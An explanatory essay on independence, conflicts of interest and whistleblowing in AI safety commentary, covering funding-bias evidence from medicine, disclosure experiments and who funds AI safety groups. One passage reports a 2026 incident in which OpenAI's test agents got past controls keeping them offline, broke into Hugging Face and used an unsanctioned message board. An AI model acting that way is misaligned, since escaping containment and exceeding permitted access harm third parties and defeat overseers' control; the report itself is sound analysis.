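# Independence, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing in AI safety and policy commentary

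## What do independence, conflict of interest and whistleblowing mean in the debate over AI?

Advanced AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, through malfunction or, as some researchers fear, by slipping out of human control. Experts disagree about how likely these harms are, and the people who know most about them usually have a stake in the answer. Many work for the companies that build the systems. Others test the systems with those companies' permission, or depend on grants from donors who already hold a view. Medicine, accounting and the study of organisations developed terms for this sort of problem decades ago, and the debate over AI has borrowed most of them. The terms have fairly exact meanings, but people tend to use them loosely in heated arguments.

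Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and decide what to publish about them. Third-party evaluators test those models or review a developer's safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and describes most such groups as nonprofits. Philanthropic funders give the grants that much research and commentary about AI risk depends on. Advocacy groups campaign for or against stricter rules. Journalists publish documents and accounts that companies have kept private, often from sources they cannot name. Political committees raise money to elect candidates who support their position and defeat those who do not.

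### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can probe a model once a company has released it, but outsiders see much less of how the company trained it, which tests it failed, what staff do with models the company never releases, or why managers judged the risk acceptable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems. According to the paper, most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer grants access, it typically uses a one-off contract whose terms few outsiders see, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models,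 so they have an interest in its proposal for more auditing with deeper access.

Current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave much the same account of this gap in an open letter of June 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the signatories wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

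AI expertise is also concentrated in companies. Hatheway (2026), in the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Both figures cover the whole private sector, and much of the hardware and many of the PhDs are at firms other than the frontier developers. But an academic who wants to check a developer's claim will often need computing power or model access from a company.

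In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models running as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises a review by METR and his own organisation, Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke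 some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

No outsider could have tested that internal model beforehand. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from the company itself or from METR and Redwood, which it asked to carry out the analysis. OpenAI also defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

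The law closes less of this gap than one might expect, because many of the harms people worry about involve no violation of law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company that trains a model better than its competitors'. A routine internal test shows that the model can easily be coaxed past its safeguards into planning and executing cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal in the United States, at least until a disaster gives a prosecutor reason to stretch a broad criminal statute. Under the law as it stood when they wrote, an employee fired for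 taking the results to a government agency might have had no recourse. California's newer frontier AI law, SB 53, covers reports of certain catastrophic risks, but Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out that protection elsewhere still often depends on a violation of law, which excludes reports about dangers that no law addresses.

### Conflict of interest

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a Harvard scholar writing about medicine. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes an early version of it, in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) instead says that a conflict exists where people have reason to believe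 that the circumstances create a substantial risk of such influence.

The primary interest is the purpose of the job, which for someone who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities is an accurate result. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Thompson regards most of them as legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the purpose of the job. He explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, though he does not think it corrupts more than the other interests.

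Pay at AI companies can create a conflict of interest. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The eventual value of that equity, roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, depends on how the company performs. An engineer paid this way who assesses whether the next model is safe to release has a conflict of interest, even if all her assessments are correct.

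Most disputes start over that last clause. A conflict of interest is a situation, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone of bias or dishonesty. Bias may arise in that situation if the engineer reads an ambiguous result too favourably, perhaps without noticing. Dishonesty requires intent, as when she knows that the model failed but reports that it passed. Thompson writes that once a secondary interest has actually distorted a judgement, the matter is no longer simply a conflict of interest and may involve negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery.

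Some people who are told they have a conflict of interest protest that they would never let money sway them. Thompson answers that outsiders cannot check this, that an inquiry into motives would be intrusive, and that decision-makers do not always know their own motives. Others ask critics to judge the work and ignore the finances. This is the better objection, and it has some merit in open science, where a sceptical reader can rerun the analysis. But Thompson replies that many of the people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and that those who can may be unable to do so until the damage is done. His reply seems stronger for AI than for much of medicine, because the material a critic would need to check a safety finding often stays inside the company.

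Conflicts also come in degrees. In Thompson's scheme, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The conflict is more serious when more is at stake, the consequences spread further, and independent reviewers cannot check the decision. A single speaking fee from a developer would rank low. A large shareholding would rank near the top if its owner decided whether a model passes and no outsider reviewed the decision. The scale also applies to safety advocates, since an analyst whose salary comes from donors alarmed about AI has a secondary interest in alarming findings. Less money is usually at stake than with equity in a developer, but Thompson measures the sum against what people in that profession normally earn, and a whole salary is a lot by that measure.

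### Independence in fact and in appearance

The most detailed tests of independence come from accounting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not treat an auditor as independent if she is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she is incapable of it. SEC's *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), a staff statement, calls this pair of tests the heart of the rule. SEC's *Final Rule* explains that the second test relies on a reasonable investor because others can generally assess a state of mind only from external facts. The commission therefore considers whether the auditor and the client have a mutual or conflicting interest, and whether the auditor is checking her own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, or serving as its advocate.

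Thompson objects to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict. He argues that they imply no real conflict exists until someone has given in to it, and that they invite charges from people who know little about the case. His standard is closer to the SEC's than this objection suggests. The SEC's test uses an investor who knows all the relevant facts, while Thompson's uses a reasonable person who judges on the relevant public ones, and neither gives weight to idle suspicion. Both standards are hard to apply to AI because the contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly private, so a reasonable outsider may not have the facts.

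A dispute from October 2026 illustrates the difference between being independent in fact and appearing independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. An evaluator who accepted strict editorial control might still reach every conclusion honestly, and so be independent in fact, but a reader who knew that the company could remove passages would have good reason to doubt the result.

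### Capture by an industry, capture by a belief

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern. Some writers use the term more widely. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, defines it as redirecting regulation from the public interest towards the interests of specific groups, and lists think tanks, NGOs and academics alongside the industry among those who seek to shape AI policy.

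*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that capture does not require bribery. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it can happen innocently when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn to those with expertise, who in AI are mainly dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. Hatheway made this kind of complaint about the White House in May 2026, when the administration was considering a working group in which industry executives and officials would develop options for vetting new models before release. Such a group creates an opportunity for capture, but to show that capture had occurred, a critic would need to find rules that serve the companies at the public's expense.

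Ideological capture is a looser notion. It means losing independent judgement through loyalty to a movement's or group's shared beliefs, without any payment. Thompson's secondary interests come close to it, since they include recognition and favours to friends. A researcher whose colleagues all expect catastrophe might find that a new model cannot do something dangerous, but not publish the result because it would sound complacent. An engineer whose friends all believe in faster progress might dismiss a worrying test result. Neither gains financially, so a disclosure form covering shares and fees would not reveal either bias.

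### Whistleblowers, dissenters and leakers

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the most widely used definition of whistleblowing. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act. She lacks the authority to stop the practice herself, but her job may require her to report it, as the jobs of internal auditors and of safety researchers at AI companies do. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, who takes hidden test results to a government agency, is a whistleblower on this definition even if her company has broken no law, because the definition covers illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones.

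It is hard to say how far the term "whistleblowing" extends. Near and Miceli count a practice as legitimate when members and society accept the organisation's authority to engage in it, and they concede that illegitimacy depends on who is judging. They exclude employees who simply suggest improvements to things they dislike, and treat this as another form of dissidence. The distinction matters for AI because developers openly build ever more capable models. An employee who finds that reckless may be right, but she is disputing a policy her employer has announced.

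That makes her a dissenter. A dissenter offers a judgement, often on publicly available facts, while a whistleblower reveals hidden facts. Another definition, which *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* sets beside Near and Miceli's, explicitly requires the whistleblower to release non-public information as a moral protest. A leaker also releases non-public information, but it either exposes no wrongdoing or danger or goes to someone with no role in correcting the problem, such as a rival firm.

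The parties to a dispute may disagree about whether someone is a leaker or a whistleblower. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed instead that they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. They look more like leakers on the company's account, but on their own they may be whistleblowers, if what they passed on concerned a danger that the evaluators could do something about. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the messages contained.

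Judging by publicised cases rather than a count, most of the AI staff who have left with a public warning have been dissenters. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is typical. His charge, quoted in Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), was that the leading companies are racing towards superintelligence at everyone's risk, which is a judgement on conduct that was already public. People like him may have no secrets to reveal, because they are alarmed by what the industry does openly, or they may have secrets they cannot reveal. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. The exit agreements that OpenAI pressed on departing staff that year would have silenced even dissenters, because they forbade criticism based on public facts.

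Readers can judge a dissenter's argument for themselves, though they have to take any inside experience behind it on trust. A whistleblower's claim is more straightforwardly true or false, but someone has to obtain the documents to check it.

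## Does funding change what researchers conclude, and does disclosing it help?

Most public claims about AI risk come from people who write papers, reports and opinion pieces as part of their job, not from whistleblowers or dissenters. A company, a government or a donor pays for the work. How much this funding affects their conclusions is partly an empirical question. Medical researchers have compared the findings of differently funded studies since the 1990s, and their results are the best available guide to how large the effect can be.

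### Drug trials and passive smoking

The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review of medical research published by Cochrane. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

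Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Only four papers had compared harms, so that result was too imprecise to be useful.

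Lisa Bero, the senior author, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, because the review rates the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low.

The pattern is also less clear in some fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the protocol for a review of surgical research, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. The only two that had searched for trials systematically were among the six. Small studies can easily miss an effect of the size Lundh and colleagues report, so this does not refute their result, but it is a reason not to assume the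 same figure holds in every field.

Much larger differences appear in research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero checked 106 review articles on its health effects, published between 1980 and 1995, for author ties to the tobacco industry. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by authors with such ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

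This number is probably a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). It could be a ratio of probabilities only if at most one in 88 of the unaffiliated reviews had reached that conclusion. Odds ratios become very large when two groups differ sharply. If, to use invented percentages, 90 per cent of affiliated reviews and 10 per cent of the others had called passive smoking harmless, the odds ratio would be 81, although the affiliated reviews would be only nine times as likely to reach that conclusion. The gap is still much larger than the one for drugs, where the odds ratio is less than two in the example of 50 and 64 studies.

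This may be partly because very few of the 106 reviews were systematic. Systematic reviews follow written rules about which studies to include. Without such rules, an author decides which studies to cite, which to call flawed and how much doubt to express, so a prior view or an employer's interest has more opportunities to affect the result. Most commentary on AI risk is also written without such rules, so the passive-smoking reviews are a closer parallel to it than the drug trials are.

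### How funding can bias research without fraud

Lundh and colleagues found little sign that sponsored trials were less careful than independent ones. The two did about equally well on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the real treatment. Differences on these standard quality checks therefore do not explain the difference in results, and critics have looked for the cause in decisions that the checks do not cover.

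A sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites Fabbri and colleagues' study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent of the projects concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, while 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Every project may have been sound, but someone who read them all would learn much more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

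The tobacco industry deliberately funded research that drew attention away from the dangers of smoking. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's Council for Tobacco Research gave most of its money to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council did fund research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2025) calls this tactic "industrial distraction" and gives the example of tobacco money for research on asbestos. That research was useful, because asbestos does cause lung cancer, but it also distracted from cigarettes.

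Another decision is what to compare a product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can accurately show that a drug is better than nothing, but not whether it is better than the drug a doctor already prescribes, which is usually what she wants to know. Similarly, an AI developer reporting that a new model is safer can choose to compare it with its own previous model or with a competitor's.

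Researchers also choose how to analyse their data. A trial may measure a dozen outcomes at several points in time, and researchers who choose which to emphasise after seeing the results will tend to pick the ones that look good. The published reports of some company-sponsored trials do not match the original protocols. A company can also mislead doctors by publishing only its successful trials, even if every published trial is accurate.

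The Cochrane review also includes six papers on whether a study's conclusions agreed with its results, and agreement was less common in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). For example, a sponsored paper might report a small and uncertain benefit in its tables but call the treatment promising in its summary, which is the only part many people read.

Finally, a funder can change a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose twenty scientists study whether a chemical is toxic. Ten use methods that tend to detect harm and ten use methods that tend not to, all in good faith. The manufacturer gives grants to the second ten, who hire more students, run more studies and publish more papers. After some years, the literature makes the chemical look safe. Each of the funded scientists could honestly say that the money hadn't influenced her findings. A donor who worries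 about AI catastrophe could have the same effect by funding only researchers who already share the worry.

### Do sponsors simply back better products?

Defenders of sponsored research reasonably reply that sponsored trials should succeed more often than others even if everyone is honest. Companies test a drug in the laboratory and in small trials before they pay for a large one, and they abandon many candidates along the way.

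The Cochrane figures cannot rule this out, because Lundh and colleagues compared groups of studies, not the same trial run with different funders. Some of the 1.27 may well reflect better products, and I know of no way to tell how much from the pooled figure.

But this kind of selection does not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, since a good drug should produce good results and conclusions that match them. It also explains less about foods, which companies do not screen as they do drugs. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study than when no company had. None of the 16 intervention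 studies sponsored only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. A company could still choose to test the property of milk it expected to look best, but that is one of the biases already described.

The passive-smoking reviews did not involve choosing a product to study, since every reviewer could draw on the same published research. Tobacco companies may have sought out reviewers who already doubted the evidence, in which case the money did not change the reviewers' opinions. Readers who relied on those reviews would still have been misled just as badly.

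### What researchers have measured in AI

*The Grey Hoodie Project* was an early attempt to look for the same problem in AI. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry programme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla went through the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, been funded by one as a student, or worked for one.

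Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent), or 32 of 33 (often quoted as 97 per cent) when student funding and past jobs were also counted.

The figure of 58 per cent for ethics researchers with direct company funding leaves out 16 whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. With those included, 39 per cent had received company funding and 65 per cent had some tie to a company, which might be an internship many years earlier. Companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists, because the share with direct funding was also 58 per cent among AI professors in general.

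None of these figures measures what the professors concluded. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics, and note that the tobacco companies' motives became clear only when litigation exposed internal documents. Their evidence of actual influence consists of individual cases, such as leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

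Later studies have covered far more papers, but most of them also measure the presence of money. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. About 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and the share peaked at 36 per cent in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for acknowledgements of company funding, and found them in only about 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The estimates differ partly because a company's employee can write a paper without acknowledging any funding.

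Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Industry funding may bring papers more attention, or it may go to researchers whose work was already prominent. Better computing resources could also make the papers more useful to others.

There is some evidence that company and university researchers choose different questions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to risks that arise once people use a system. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many that mentioned misinformation and related problems (53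 against 8, after adjusting for shared authorship).

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems, but by their own count universities neglected them too. Papers on all the high-risk areas together made up 4 per cent of company output and 6 per cent of university output. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did to hallucinations, coding errors and other failures of accuracy, which customers complain about. This fits the idea that commercial interests affect the choice of topic. But Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief in existential risk for drawing attention away from everyday harms, and a count of papers cannot separate the influence of money from that of belief.

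The most thorough recent study of this kind concerns social media, where academics depend on companies for data much as AI researchers depend on them for models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie meant that an author had received funding from one of these companies, worked for it or collaborated with its staff, recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. About 49 per cent of the articles had such a tie, but a reader could find it in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one.

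Articles with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that blame users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported researchers whose priorities already suited the companies.

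For some commercial AI products, the findings of industry-funded studies can be compared with those of other studies. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for broken bones in medical images, separates studies by funding. The software detected 94 per cent of fractures in the four industry-funded studies with usable data, against 89 per cent in the 11 others. It correctly cleared 86 per cent of images without fractures in the industry-funded studies, against 90 per cent in the others. The industry-funded results were better on one measure and worse on the other, and the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign of bias in the sponsors' favour.

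The AI studies therefore establish that company money is common, and they give some reason to think it affects which subjects people study. They do not establish that it changes what researchers conclude. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better test, comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the job changed their views or they took the job because their views had already changed.

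### What disclosure does to advisers and their audience

An obvious response to so many unreported ties is to require people to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg recommend it for AI as well. When they wrote, the main association for language processing research did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and they proposed a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

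Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the people it is meant to protect. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more if their guess was accurate. They did not get a good look at the jar, but received advice from another participant who had seen it more closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the participants advised by this second group were told how their adviser was paid.

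Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about the conflict, and those people did not discount the advisers' figures enough to compensate.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the guesser takes off $1, so she guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the guesser takes off $3, so she guesses $25. Her discount has tripled, but her guess is now $5 too high instead of $3. Disclosure helps her only if it increases her discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

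Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading listeners who have had fair warning. The other is strategic, with advisers raising their figures to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply. They examined both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The listener's mistake is easier to understand, because she knows the adviser has a reason to exaggerate but can't tell how exaggerated the advice is, and she has no better estimate of her own. The reader of a company's safety report is in much the same position.

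In some later experiments, feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harmful effects of disclosure, as Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. They reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Their point is fair when applied to AI researchers, most of whom presumably believe what they write, although Cain was defending his own earlier result. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

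Reputation could restrain AI commentators too, since they publish repeatedly under their own names, but only if their audience eventually finds out who was right. Someone who claims that a new model cannot write working malware may be proved wrong within weeks, while an estimate that the chance of catastrophe this century is 1 per cent, or 50 per cent, may never be proved wrong.

None of this is a good argument for secrecy, because disclosure also lets other people study the effects of funding, a benefit the coin-jar experiments do not measure. Researchers could compare thousands of drug trials because most trial reports declare who paid for them. Abdalla and Abdalla had to leave 118 of their 267 professors out of the main calculation because those professors' funding information was missing.

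Disclosure alone may not be enough. Abdalla and Abdalla favour "sequestration", ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and the academics who study their effects on society. They concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so strict sequestration could leave independent researchers with very little to study.

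### How much of the medical evidence applies to AI?

In medicine, trial registries record what researchers plan to measure before they have results, so outsiders can notice when a trial goes unpublished or its main outcome changes. AI commentary lacks such a system. If a think tank commissions five reports on AI risk and publishes only the three it likes, there is usually no public record of the other two.

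Doctors also broadly agree on what counts as a good outcome for a patient, and a drug company's interest in a trial's result is obvious. It is less clear which findings about AI favour a funder. A report that a model can carry out cyberattacks may embarrass its developer, but it also advertises the model's abilities. The same report may help a group whose donors fear AI with its next grant application. Nobody could sort such reports into favourable and unfavourable as neatly as medical researchers sort drug trials, so it would be a mistake to apply the 1.27 or the 88 to AI.

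The ways bias enters do carry over to AI commentary, because they depend on how much freedom authors have and whom funders choose to support. Authors have a great deal of freedom in this kind of writing. It is reasonable to expect some bias towards the funder's view, whether the funder is a developer or a worried donor.

But this is a weak reason to reject any particular finding. In the earlier example, 64 of every 100 sponsored drug studies were favourable, but 50 would have been favourable even at the rate for independent studies. Readers learn more by checking whether the conclusions go beyond the results, what comparison the study used, and which questions the funder never seems to pay for. Agreement between people whose funders would prefer opposite answers is especially informative, because the same bias is unlikely to explain both people's conclusions.

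## Who pays for commentary on AI safety and policy?

Much of the money for research and commentary on AI risk has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so some of the wealth that funds warnings about AI now depends on the value of a company that builds it. Opponents of AI regulation also have rich backers, whose interest in the outcome is usually easier to see.

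### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a legally separate organisation that finds and recommends grants for Good Ventures and, increasingly, for other donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion since it began and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

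Most of Coefficient Giving's money goes to causes other than AI. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it spent about $336 million on AI safety up to 2024, or 12 per cent of its giving, according to Longterm Wiki, a database that collects grant records. In 2026 it set aside $1 billion for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. But individual AI grants have become very large. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, received $36 million in November 2025. Epoch AI, which publishes widely quoted statistics on AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, on top of $3.3 million earlier in the year, according to its *Funders* page. The Redwood grant and the larger Epoch grant together equal more than a sixth of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety up to 2024.

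### The $40 billion projection

Far more money may become available. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares, which would let founders, staff and early investors turn them into cash. Many of these people have promised to give much of it away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, although these pledges are not legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

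Berger told Smith that this wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, it would come to $37 billion. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so the new money would add about 6 per cent.

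The spending rate is probably the weakest assumption. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that AI donors, like earlier rich donors, will end up closer to that minimum than to the high end. At 5 per cent, the annual figure falls to $18.5 billion, and it would fall further if a listing failed or share prices dropped.

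If the new donors gave AI safety the 12 per cent share it once had at Open Philanthropy, the field would receive $2.2 billion a year at the lower spending rate and $4.4 billion at the higher one. Even the lower figure would transform the field. Many of the donors would owe their wealth to the companies that safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the valuations of frontier AI companies. A group hoping for future donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason not to annoy them, even if none of them asks for anything in return.

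### Kevin Bass's argument

A cruder version of this worry reached a large audience in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and had suggested METR for the job. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post had nearly 5 million views, and said it had not checked whether the claims were true.

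Bass argues that METR, an AI evaluator, is "on Anthropic's payroll" through its funders. He says Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they have grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion and now make up most of the portfolio. He also says Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of groups that includes METR. He reasons that if Anthropic failed, METR's funders would fail and so would METR, which therefore cannot damage Anthropic without endangering itself. He adds that the same money pays the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism to spread alarm about AI, which creates demand for evaluators such as METR.

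### How big is the stake, and who holds it?

Bass's $7.7 billion is an upper limit. According to Protos, Forbes estimated that the couple had donated a holding of up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. Multiplying the two gives Bass's figure. The true value is still very likely to be in the billions, but it could be much lower, since nobody outside has seen the shareholding and each new funding round dilutes existing investors.

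Forbes described the recipient as an unnamed nonprofit vehicle. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but its latest available tax filing doesn't show whether it holds the shares. The filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, so Anthropic does not appear.

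The same filing shows total assets of $10.1 billion. If Good Ventures held $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares on top of those assets, they would be 43 per cent of the total. That percentage would be higher if Good Ventures has since spent down its other holdings, and lower if the stake is below the $7.7 billion ceiling. Bass's claim that Anthropic makes up most of the portfolio could therefore be true, but only if every uncertain point went in his favour. Even if Anthropic became worthless, Good Ventures would probably still have billions of dollars to give away, because the couple's fortune came from Facebook.

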